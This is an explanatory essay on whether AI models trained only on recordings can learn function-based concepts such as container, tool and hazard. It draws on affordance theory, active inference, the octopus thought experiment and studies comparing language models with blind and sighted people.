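# Can models trained without action acquire the function-based concepts that human goals depend on?

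## Concepts defined by use, and what it means to learn without acting

A function-based concept groups things by what they do or what someone can do with them. Examples include container, tool, hazard, seat, shelter and toy. People use these concepts to tell others what they want because the listener can then choose the object. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now receive many of their instructions in this form, but they have learned mostly from recordings, meaning text, photographs and video that people made for other purposes. It is an open question whether a system can acquire function-based concepts from recordings alone, or whether it has to act on things and observe the consequences.

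Suppose someone asks a household robot to put leftover soup in a container, find a tool to knock a loose nail back into the floorboard, and keep the floor free of hazards while the baby is up. The words "container," "tool" and "hazard" describe what an object can do, not its shape or material. A glass jar, a steel pan and a plastic tub look different but can all hold soup, while a colander can't, even though it is shaped like a bowl and made of steel like the pan. Either a hammer or a stone can drive the nail. Hazards are even more varied, and include a marble, a puddle and a trailing cable. Whether something is a hazard also depends on where it is, since the marble is harmless on a high shelf and the water in the puddle was harmless in a glass.

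Shape is still easier to learn than function. *Beyond the Shape of Things*, a study of how infants learn nouns, offers two reasons. An observer can see an object's shape at a glance, and it usually stays the same, whereas its function is apparent only when somebody handles it, and often only for a moment. A function also has more parts: someone who acts, the thing they use, often a second thing they use it on, and a change over time, as when an empty spoon fills with food. The point in dispute is whether the learner has to be the one handling the object.

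### What a thing affords, and to whom

An affordance is an action that an object or place makes possible for a particular agent. The American perceptual psychologist James J. Gibson, who coined the noun, defined affordances in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) as what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". The last phrase matters for the third part of the household request because it means that hazards are affordances too. A knife affords both cutting and being cut, and a fire affords both warmth and burns.

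The same surface offers different things to different animals. On Gibson's account, ground supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, and large and rigid enough for that animal. A pond's surface can support a water bug but not a large mammal. A seat has the same four properties and is also at knee height, so a child's seat is lower than an adult's. A hand that can grasp a five-inch cube cannot grasp a ten-inch one. These properties are body-relative, meaning that an object has them only in relation to a particular body.

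The psychologist William Warren put a number on this with stairs, in an experiment that *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes. Short and tall participants looked at steps of different heights and judged whether they could climb them. Warren found for each group the critical height, the one that participants judged climbable half the time. It was higher for the tall group, but when he divided it by leg length the difference between the groups disappeared. People judged a step climbable if it was lower than about 0.88 of their leg length. His biomechanical model derived the critical height $R_c$ from the length of the whole leg $L$, the upper leg $L_u$ and the lower leg $L_l$:

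$$R_c = L + L_u - L_l$$

By the 0.88 ratio, someone with 90 cm legs can climb a 70 cm ledge (their limit is 79 cm), but someone with 75 cm legs cannot (their limit is 66 cm). The participants judged this by eye, without climbing anything, though presumably all of them had climbed stairs for years. Warren (2021) similarly argues in *Information Is Where You Find It* that vision provides information about whether a gap is passable, scaled to the walker's own actions.

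Langley, Sridharan and Meadows, in *Representation, Use, and Acquisition of Affordances in Cognitive Systems* (2018), describe an affordance as a relation among the way an agent uses an object, the object's structure, and the agent's characteristics. A sledgehammer has the right structure for hammering, but it affords hammering only to an agent strong enough to lift and swing it. They add that many affordances come in degrees. The back of a hatchet drives a nail well, a flat-heeled shoe less well, and a screwdriver is no use. Complex affordances also break down into simpler ones, so a tool that an agent can lift still fails as a hammer if the handle slips out of its grip or the head is too narrow to hit the nail. The proposal is theoretical, and they report no working system that implements it, but it gives a fair idea of how much a learner would have to represent to pick out "a tool for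 this nail".

### What a thing is for

Function differs from affordance, though people conflate them in ordinary speech. Gibson's postbox is a borderline example. It affords posting letters whether or not a passer-by has one to post, but only in a community with a postal system, so nobody could identify this affordance from the metal box alone.

The psychologists Lawrence Barsalou, Steven Sloman and Sergio Chaigneau proposed the HIPE theory to explain how people combine the two. It is named for its four components: history (why someone made the object), intention (the goal of the person now using it), physical structure, and event (what happens during use, above all the user's action). People link these in a small causal model. The maker's purpose shapes the structure, the user's goal leads to the action, and structure and action together produce the outcome. History and goal should add little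 if someone fully knows the structure and the action, but they help fill in either one when it is unclear.

In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) describe the original experiment on people and give the same scenarios to language models. Participants read about Jane, who wants to wipe up a spill and makes an object from a bundle of thick cloth and a four-foot stick. John later finds the object and presses it against another spill. In altered versions, the experimenters spoiled one element at a time (history, structure, goal or action), for instance by replacing the cloth with plastic bags to spoil the structure. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether John had probably wiped up the water, whether the scene illustrated the function of a mop, and whether "mop" was an appropriate name. Spoiling the structure lowered the ratings more than spoiling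 the history did, and spoiling the action lowered them more than spoiling the goal. History and goal still had some effect of their own, so the strictest version of the theory, in which they have no effect once structure and action are known, is slightly too simple.

Naming follows partly different rules. In that experiment, structure mattered most in naming. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) found that children, too, use different information to judge what an object is for and what kind of object it is. They judged the kind by what the designer intended, provided that the object's other use was idiosyncratic.

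An object's function can differ from what it affords. A cup with a crack through it still has the function of holding drink, but it no longer affords holding drink to anybody. Philosophers call what an artefact is supposed to do its "proper function". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* sets out Ruth Millikan's view that an object owes its proper function to the history of its kind. People kept making cups because earlier cups held drink. Damage to one cup doesn't change that history, so the cup counts as a container that has failed. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* reaches the same conclusion from the notion of a goal. People can attain their goals or fail to, so the concept of a technical artefact includes the difference between working and malfunctioning.

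A sealed jar is a subtler case than the cracked cup, because the crack removes the affordance for everyone and the lid removes it only for some agents. The jar is sound and its function is storing food, but it affords storing soup only to an agent with the grip to turn the lid. An adult with arthritis or a robot with a weak two-fingered gripper may be unable to use it.

An object can also have an affordance without the matching function. A plate can serve as a saucer for a potted plant, and the heel of a shoe can drive a nail. Philosophers disagree about what to call these uses. Karen Neander holds that someone who picks up the shoe to pound the nail gives it that function at that moment. Beth Preston distinguishes proper function from what she calls system function, the causal role an object plays in a larger arrangement. This is a practical problem for people giving instructions, because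 the same kind of word can refer to either an affordance or a function. Someone who says "Find a tool" usually wants an object with the right affordance, so the shoe will do. In "Put the cups away", the cups are identified by function and name, so the cracked one is included. Someone who says "Put the soup in a container" has both in mind, since a clean watering can would hold the soup but few people would want the robot to use it.

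### A ladder of training data

The table lists six kinds of training data in rough order of how much of this they capture, from least to most. It uses the same example for each: hot soup cracking a cold glass jar.

| Kind of data | What the learner gets | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A written warning that hot soup can crack cold glass | The look of the jar, the pouring, the forces |
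| Still images | A photograph of the jar, whole or in pieces | The change from one to the other |
| Video | The pouring and the cracking, in order | The exact movements and forces |
| Video with recorded actions | The same, with the path and grip of the hand as numbers | A body like the learner's own |
| Another agent's logs | That agent's camera views, commands and results | Any say over what happens next |
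| The learner's own interaction | The result of a pour that the learner chose, and the chance to try again with cooler soup | Whatever the learner never tries |

The first five rows are passive training, in which the learner has no control over what happens next. In the last row, interaction, the learner chooses actions and observes their effects. Moving from one row to the next does not by itself solve the problem of body-relativity. A film of a staircase contains the height of the steps and perhaps the legs of the person on them, but not the legs of whoever will use what is learned from it. Gibson thought that perceiving the world always involves perceiving oneself, and a recording can supply at most the information about the world.

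Roboticists sort their data somewhat differently. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) arrange it in a pyramid, with the most plentiful data at the base and the data closest to a working robot at the top. Web text, images and video form the base. The layers above it are, in order, simulation, recordings of people doing tasks, demonstrations people make with a handheld gripper, and recordings from robots. They judge that the web layer contains no information about contact or consequence. That seems right for measured forces but too strong for text, which contains many accounts of things breaking and people slipping.

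Real-robot data, the top of Ye and colleagues' pyramid, is also lower on the ladder than it looks. They define it as data from a robot that a person controls remotely or that follows a script. A model that trains on it learns from another agent's logs, even if the robot in the logs is identical to its own. For example, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a robot model that Xiaomi (2026) presented in July, was trained first on 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, and then on a mixture that includes more than 7,200 hours of robot data from real homes. Both stages, as Xiaomi describes them, used trajectories that already existed. Ye and colleagues also list records of failure and recovery among the signals that remain scarce. This is a serious gap for learning about hazards, because successful demonstrations contain few of the spills and breakages that make something a hazard.

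Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, start at the bottom of the ladder. In pretraining, the long first phase, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in material that already exists, and many models train on images too. All of this is passive. Later phases are not. Developers let frontier models write and run code, operate programs and browse the web, and reward them for success, so that the model chooses actions and learns from what follows. That is interaction, but with software, and it seldom extends to the physical world. (The phrase "tool use" can mislead here. In work on language models it usually means calling on a search engine or a calculator.)

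Passive training also doesn't rule out acting later. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), agents trained purely by imitating expert data were then allowed to intervene, that is, to set a variable themselves instead of just observing its value. They could infer and use causal links that were absent from their training data. It is harder to determine how much a model could learn about the effects of actions from observation without ever intervening.

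### Verdicts, reasons and execution

Asking whether a model "has" the concept of a container is too coarse, because having a concept can mean at least three things. The least demanding is to judge correctly that the jar will hold soup, the colander will not, and the puddle is dangerous. A model may do this by recall, since much text already pairs jars with soup and hammers with nails.

Having the right reasons is more demanding, because the model's verdict has to depend on the features that make it true and change when they change. A model's confidence that John wiped up the water should fall if plastic bags replace the cloth on Jane's stick, but not if the cloth is merely a different colour. Novel-use tests try to test for this by asking which object would serve a purpose that it does not normally serve, where recall helps less. Even good results leave room for doubt, and Musker and Pavlick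 were themselves hesitant to treat a model's success on tests designed for people as evidence of human-like processing.

Execution is the ability to carry out the action with a particular body, which here means gripping the jar, getting the lid off and pouring without spilling. Langley and colleagues similarly distinguish concepts, which pick out classes of objects and relations, from skills, which specify when a sequence of actions produces a given result. They count affordances as concepts but tie each one closely to a skill. They expect an agent to learn the simplest affordances by induction, for example by trying to grasp various objects and comparing the successes with the failures.

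Psychologists divide human knowledge of objects in much the same way, into knowledge of function and knowledge of manipulation. *The Development of Object Function and Manipulation Knowledge* discusses an experiment by Perraudin and Mounoud on priming, in which one item speeds up the response to a related one. Pairs that share a function, such as cup and glass, produced priming only from the age of seven. Five-year-olds showed it mainly for things that people use together, such as bottle and glass. Perraudin and Mounoud concluded that five-year-olds access an object's function through the action that goes with it. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not test the two kinds of knowledge side by side.

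An assistant that only gives advice could do useful work with verdicts and reasons. The household robot also needs execution, and its verdicts must hold for its own gripper, not just for the hands of the people whose writing and videos it learned from. It must also judge what counts as a "hazard" for the baby, whose body differs from both the robot's and a typical adult's. The robot can roll over a marble without noticing, but the baby can choke on it. Gibson held that a child begins with what things afford her and must then learn what they afford other people. A robot that had learned everything by acting with its own body would still need to learn what things afford others.

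## The view that such concepts require acting

Some neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers doubt that a machine could learn what a container or a hazard is from recordings alone. *Generating meaning* (2024), by Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, is one of the clearest recent statements of this view. The group includes the neuroscientists Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, and they contrast living things with "passive AI". In their view, an animal's model of the world has to capture and control what the animal will sense as a result of its own actions, and the animal keeps testing that model by acting. They consider this essential to genuine understanding.

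That short case combines two arguments. The constitutive argument is that meaning consists in controlling the consequences of one's own actions. The testing argument is that a learner corrects its concepts only if the world can prove it wrong. People often add an omission argument, that text has gaps because nobody writes down what everyone with a body knows. The difference matters because video might fill gaps in text, but it would not help if meaning consists in control. Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, moves between all three arguments within a few sentences. He calls text a "verbal fossil trail" of human action, notes that a text model cannot test its own predictions, and suggests that only intervening in the world anchors knowledge to it.

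### Meaning as control

The constitutive argument starts from active inference, a theory of brain function that Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Neural representation in active inference*, explain in some detail. On this theory the brain has a generative model, a statistical description of how hidden states of the world $x$ (an apple, say) produce observations $y$ (an image on the retina). When predictions and observations disagree, an animal can change its beliefs, which is perception, or change the world, which is action. Both reduce a quantity called variational free energy:

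$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(x)\,\|\,P(x \mid y)\big] - \ln P(y)$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the animal's current belief and $P(x \mid y)$ is the belief that the observation would justify. The first term measures how far apart they are, and perception reduces it. The second term is large when the observation is improbable under the model, and the animal can reduce it by acting to get a more expected observation. Animals have built-in expectations of the conditions they need to survive, such as a body temperature of about 37°C, so an overheated animal looks for shade.

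The paper illustrates this with a simulated finger that has a single angle. In the first run, the finger is vertical, but the system believes it is horizontal and cannot move it. After about 100 steps, the system has reached the correct belief by sensing alone. In the second run, the system starts with a correct belief and can move the finger, but it has a preference for horizontal, which it treats as a prediction. After about 100 steps, the finger is horizontal. The third run keeps the preference but removes the movement, and the system settles on a false belief somewhere between the two angles.

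Extending the argument from fingers to concepts takes a further step. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, use the example of a request to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. A person who hears this request has handled many objects, and learned the word "fragile" after handling some of them. Most current robot models learn in the opposite order, starting with language and attaching other kinds of data to it. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, add that an animal's model includes what is good or bad for the animal itself. Burns and falls matter to a child before she has a word for them, whereas a system for which nothing is good or bad would have only the word "hazard". *The Problem of Meaning* makes a similar complaint about computers in general, that the information they process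 means something to their users but nothing to them.

In *Ecological Empiricism* (2024), the philosopher Gottfried Vosgerau describes how a concept might grow out of movement. He takes natural concepts to be those that interaction with the world reveals. A baby makes many movements without intending to, even before birth, and registers which sensations follow. From this she learns what he calls basic affordances, such as being soft or being something one can bump into. She then learns which visible features go with them, and so what it is to look soft. Finally she disregards the part her own movements played, and "something I can bump into" becomes the concept of being solid.

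Vosgerau also uses this account against Gibson, who thought that people perceive affordances directly. A paper chair that looks exactly like a wooden one looks fit to sit on but isn't. Vosgerau therefore treats the chair's appearance as only evidence, and holds that the child learned what it indicates by moving and touching. But if the finished concept leaves out the child's own movements, as it does in the last step of his account, a learner that never moved might acquire the same concept in another way.

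The constitutive argument is hard to test by itself. If understanding consists in control, a passive model that sorted every container correctly would still not understand containers, so no test score could count against the argument. It becomes testable if its proponents add that the order of learning matters. They would then predict that a robot that started with words would remain worse with fragile cups than one that started by handling things, even after some practice. Pezzulo and colleagues were cautious about such claims in 2026, writing that it is unclear whether the mostly passive approach will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space.

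The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argues that interaction with the world is a cause of cognition, not part of it. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) summarises a workshop talk in which he supported this view with the case of patients given drugs that block signals from nerves to muscles. These patients cannot move for a time but stay conscious and keep thinking. Lisa Miracchi, another philosopher at the workshop, replied that such exceptional cases do not show that outside factors are irrelevant to what thoughts mean. The patients had also acted for years before receiving the drug, so their cases do not show whether a mind could develop without acting. They do make it less plausible that meaning requires control from moment to moment. If acting is only one cause of having a concept, passive training could be another.

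Pezzulo, Parr and Friston concede that if robots can follow instructions such as clearing a house, it may not matter for many applications whether their internal operations count as understanding. A parent who asks for a floor free of hazards, for example, wants the marble gone before the baby finds it. Having something to lose also may not help the robot here, since the marble endangers the baby and not the robot.

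The argument may also apply to language models only temporarily. In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit concludes that they fit the theory of active inference except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results. Kulveit also lists reasons why this loop may close, and it has already begun to close for software.

### The octopus and the coconut catapult

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) make a narrower claim, about text alone. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent, meaning what a speaker uses the expression to get across. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only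 on text cannot learn these pairs, however much text it gets, because its training data contains expressions but no intents.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A may well be satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks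 how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

"Catapult" and "weapon" are function-based concepts, and the bear emergency in effect tests whether the octopus can find a new use for sticks. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus's language will eventually diverge from that of someone who can connect words to the world. They tried the emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and none of its five answers would have helped. One was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also presented arithmetic as a case of connecting language to an external world. When they had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", it never produced eight, and they wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model. They were wrong about that, because later models that learned from text alone could add small numbers easily.

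The octopus story doesn't separate recognising a coconut from knowing what coconuts, ropes and sticks do. The octopus would certainly fail to pick a coconut out of a row of objects. But a large enough body of messages would mention that rope ties things together, that a bundle of sticks is heavier than one stick, and that animals back away from some things and not others. An octopus that had worked out how these facts fit together might give usable advice about a bear that it couldn't recognise. Bender and Koller reply that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses, but this follows only if the octopus does not generalise.

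Their argument gives little support to the view that a learner must act. They accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning if its text came with some grounding, such as photographs. They also accept that unit tests in program code on the web provide partial grounding if the learner can interpret them, since the tests state what output a piece of code should give for a certain input. They come closest to the view that action is required when they discuss children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds in short sessions with a live speaker but not from television or radio. But those findings concern contact with other people, and the children were learning a language, not the uses of things.

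### What people leave unsaid

Even if text can teach what things do, it does so unevenly. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. A recipe writer may tell the cook to pour the soup into a container, but won't add that the container should have a bottom. As a result, how often people mention something is a poor guide to how common it is, a problem computational linguists call reporting bias. In Bender and Koller's example, people rarely mention that a dog has four legs because most dogs do.

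The psychologist Arthur Glenberg and the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones apply this kind of reasoning to affordances in a 2023 essay for The Conversation. They report three questions on which the answers of GPT-3, a text-only model, differed from most people's. It favoured a stone over a paper map for fanning barbecue coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt, and a hamburger bun over a paper sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work. Overall, it did better than a language model Glenberg had tested about 20 years earlier, but significantly worse than people. Glenberg and Jones argue that people do better because they have bodies. In their account, people know that they can fold a wrapper and that it is about the size of a head, and they can use things in ways that statistics about language do not capture.

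If Glenberg and Jones are right, models' errors should cluster where the answer is too obvious for anyone to write down or too odd for anyone to have tried. More text of the same kind should help little, while pictures and video should help more. Their essay contains mixed evidence on this. GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text, answered all three questions correctly. Glenberg and Jones suggest that it may have been exposed to the questions before, or that its size and visual training helped. They then found a new question that it got wrong, rating a cup with the bottom cut off as better for holding water than a lightbulb with the bottom cut off. A cup without a bottom can't hold water, so GPT-4 apparently relied on the name. These examples illustrate the argument, but a handful of questions to two models, both now several generations old, can't settle it.

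The omission argument has a more basic weakness as a case for acting, which is that a learner could infer some of what people leave unstated. Nobody writes that a stone is useless for fanning a fire, but plenty of people write that stones are heavy and hard and that fanning means moving air, and a learner could put these together. The argument also covers only text, because Grice's rule doesn't apply to what a camera records. A film of a barbecue shows the map bending and the coals glowing whether or not anyone thought it worth mentioning. Glenberg and Jones compare a model that sees images to a child who learns about the world from television, which is easier than learning from radio, but they still hold that humanlike understanding requires interaction. The omissions don't support that last step, so they need a different argument for it.

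### Being proved wrong

Machine-learning researchers tend to make the testing argument. Its most prominent advocates are David Silver, known for the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect a new generation of agents to acquire superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that AI's deepest question is how a machine can learn for itself to solve problems, and that giving it the knowledge humans already have does not answer that question.

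Suppose a learner believes that any glass jar can hold hot soup. If it trains passively, it will keep that belief until a counterexample appears in data someone else selected. An agent can test the belief by pouring hot soup into a jar. Clark compares the passive learner to someone with a huge library of past experiments who can never run a new one. The agent can also choose which experiment to run. Pezzulo and colleagues describe how animals estimate what they could learn from a situation and explore accordingly, so a learner that was unsure only about thin glass could focus its trials there.

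This argument makes the clearest predictions. Where their training data is sparse, passive models should make confident, persistent errors, particularly about unusual objects and the learner's own body. A few trials that the learner chooses should correct these errors better than a lot more of the same data. Agents that act should also discover uses for objects that no person has recorded, since, as Pezzulo, Parr and Friston put it, learning only from human data may impose a ceiling.

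A passive learner can still make errors that lead to its correction. A video model that predicts an intact jar, and then gets frames of a shattered one, has made an error about the world, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. But the model can't choose what to test. How much this limits it depends on whether its data already shows what a test would have shown, and Pezzulo, Parr and Friston allow that a sufficiently large and varied dataset might contain every contingency that matters. They also note that physical trials are slow and wear out machines. For hazards, the most informative experiment is often the accident itself, and a robot should not learn by trial which marbles a baby can choke on.

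Acting on the physical world also corrects only some mistakes about function. If the robot pours the soup into a clean watering can, the soup stays in, so more pouring won't reveal that a watering can is not meant for soup. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the environment instead of from a person's advance judgement of an action. Such rewards would catch this mistake only if they included the reaction of the person who wanted the soup. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston propose that machines learn through continuing interaction with people as well as objects, though they say this is still largely unexplored.

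## The view that records of other people's actions are enough

According to the passive-data view, a learner can acquire function-based concepts from records of what other people did. Someone who writes that hot soup cracked a cold glass jar has usually poured the soup or watched it happen, so the sentence records an action and its result. Text and video contain an enormous number of such records, made by people who had bodies, purposes and something to lose. On this view, a model can learn from these actions without acting itself, just as a chemistry student learns from experiments that she will never repeat.

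Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, develop this idea into a theory of what language models learn. They start from the individual, who builds an internal model of the world by sensing and moving. In a standard description of such a model, the next state of the world depends on its present state and on what the agent does:

$$z_{t+1} \sim p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

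Here $z_t$ is the state at time $t$ (a cold, intact jar), $a_t$ is the action (pouring in hot soup) and $z_{t+1}$ is the next state (a cracked jar). As people talk to each other over time, their language comes to encode a "collective world model" that combines what they have all learned. A language model recovers an approximation of it by learning to predict text. In these terms, a written warning about the jar already contains an action $a_t$ that a person chose. The contribution is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much language models know about jars.

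Text is an incomplete record of people's actions, but a learner can sometimes recover a lot from it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that someone who tracks the moon can work out how gravity behaves, because gravity moves the moon. Similarly, people's concepts produced the text, so a model might be able to infer those concepts from it. The paper also cites AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training included no zinc ions, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one would sit.

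### Functions that depend on people

The case for records is strongest where a function depends on what people intend and agree on. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or larger than a house for very large packages, so a stamp needs none of the physical features of ordinary stamps. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. Handling stamps would teach a learner little of this, but people write at length about payment, letters and delivery. The same goes for the watering can, since people write about watering cans in gardens and soup in kitchens.

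Piantadosi and Hill use such cases to defend conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. The equation $f = m \cdot a$ states how force, mass and acceleration are related without exactly defining any of them, and most people can think with it even though they couldn't say what a force ultimately is. Similarly, a model would have much of the concept of a container if it related containers in the right way to pouring, leaking, lids and being full. On this account, Bender and Koller's octopus may have other parts of the concept of a coconut even though it doesn't know what one looks like. But Piantadosi and Hill write that experience of agency, and of surroundings like ours, may lead to the richest understanding.

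Relations between concepts don't settle what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. People there draw the same inferences about "water" but refer to something else. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word's history can settle its reference. In their example, Luke has heard only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's words may refer too. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) contains an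 objection based on Saul Kripke, a founder of this approach, who held that a speaker must also intend to use the name as others do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) includes a similar warning that an inherited link to the world may not be enough.

This dispute matters less for the household robot than it seems to. Putnam also noted that people can refer to elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart, but a person who can't tell them apart might cut down the wrong tree. Similarly, a robot could refer to hazards and still leave the marble on the floor because it didn't recognize the marble as one.

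### What people born blind know about seeing

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. People who lack one of the senses provide more direct evidence of what can be learned from language.

The psychologist Marina Bedny and her group at Johns Hopkins University have studied what people born blind know about vision. Wang, Musz and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive Theory of Vision in Congenitally Blind and Sighted Adults*, read short stories to 20 adults who were blind from birth and 40 who were sighted. In each story, someone glances or stares at another person, who is right next to them, across the street or at the other end of the block. Participants rated how likely the observer was to notice features such as a pea-sized mole,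 eye colour or a hat. The researchers then fitted a model of visibility $f$:

$$\log f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i \log x_i$$

The $x_i$ are properties of the scene, such as distance and size, and each weight $\beta_i$ measures how much that property matters. Looking time had two values, one for a glance and one for a stare. The weights had the same signs in every group, so people born blind also knew that things are harder to see when they are far away, small or only glimpsed. But the blind group's weight for distance was −0.12, compared with −0.36 and −0.26 in the two sighted groups. Blind participants also gave less weight to size and rated things as more visible overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that people can develop a theory of vision without seeing, possibly through language, and that visual experience fine-tunes it.

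In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scenarios of this kind, about hearing as well as seeing. Both models' judgements correlated highly with those of blind and sighted people, and GPT-4 showed human-like effects of size, distance and looking time. But both models underestimated what people can perceive, whereas the blind participants in Wang's study gave higher ratings than the sighted ones. The models and the blind participants identified the right factors but were less accurate about amounts. If affordances follow the same pattern, a model could easily learn from text that longer legs allow higher steps, but its estimate might be far from Warren's figure of 0.88 unless somebody had written that figure down.

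The group's work on colour bears more directly on function. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various artefacts were likely to have. The artefacts came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and being colourful would help only one of each pair serve its purpose. Both groups expected that one to have more colours. Their estimates also correlated strongly with other people's ratings of how much being colourful would help each object do its job (0.82 for blind participants and 0.84 for sighted ones). One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. The blind participants seem to have used an object's purpose to work out an appearance they had never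 seen.

GPT-4 did somewhat less well on the same task. Its estimates correlated at 0.5 on average with those of individual blind participants, whose own estimates correlated at 0.59 with the sighted average. It was far off on a few items, such as scrapbooking tape. It also began its explanation about the manual with "Most I've seen", which would be true of the people it learned from.

These results give the passive-data view only partial support. Bedny's group treat GPT-4 as a text-only model, but Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that OpenAI appears to have pretrained it on images too. The blind participants could also walk, touch and handle things, and had walked the length of a block and turned the pages of books. Their answers show that language can make up for a missing sense in someone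 who acts. People born without hands are a closer parallel to a learner that cannot act.

### Human-like structure from predicting text

Models trained only to predict text allow a cleaner test of learning from text alone. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, and ran parts of the test on 66 others. They gave the model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded its internal state as it predicted the word "moon". With 24 worked examples in the prompt, it produced exactly the right word for 89% of the objects.

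The researchers then compared the internal states for different objects to see which objects the model represented as similar. These similarities could be used to sort objects into people's categories with 91% accuracy. Predictions from the internal states correlated at above 0.5 with people's ratings on 48 of 52 scales, such as how fast animals are, and the states also helped to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects. The match was weaker when people had to pick the odd one out of three pictured objects. The model agreed with them 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a maximum of about 68% given how often people disagree with each other. It did worst when people had relied on colour or texture.

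None of these tasks tested knowledge of what people can do with an object, and similarity is a poor guide to use. A colander resembles a steel pan more than a plastic tub does, but unlike the tub, it cannot hold soup. Shape matters a great deal to whether an object can hold soup, and it was also among the properties that the model captured less well, after colour and texture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues add that models do not necessarily use this structure during ordinary text generation.

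Xu, Peng and colleagues found that language models agreed less with people when rating how words relate to the senses, and least when rating how they relate to actions with parts of the body. They compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. On scales such as pleasantness and size, agreement between a model and a person was not clearly lower than agreement between two people in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily actions, and all six involved GPT-4.

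The researchers suggest that people may describe movements less often, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. Only the second explanation would be a problem for learning from records in general, because video shows movements that nobody describes. The ratings also don't directly measure whether a model knows how things are used. A model could misjudge how much people experience "flower" with their torsos and still know what a hammer is for. The models date from 2023, but *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large and consistent gap between people and the 21 frontier and open models it covers. That paper concerns abstract concepts, so it bears only indirectly on tools.

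### Borrowed grounding

There is also a deflationary version of the passive-data view, on which models give good answers only because people have already done the work of connecting words to the world. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, defend it using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects and the arrows between them. Suppose that someone in situation $h$ wonders what will hold soup. $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of conclusions that an idealised person could draw from reliable human writing, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set that a user would take from the model's answer. The model is sound in that situation if it adds nothing of its own:

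$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

If the writing supports only the jar and the tub, and the model adds the colander, the colander is a hallucination. The diagram also has an arrow for people's direct experience of the world, which is not part of the model's route. Floridi and colleagues hold that understanding "grasp" involves knowing what it feels like to close one's fingers around an object, or to have been too weak to grasp a heavy one. They grant that the relations inside a model may resemble those between human concepts, but regard the model's relations as shadows of meaning.

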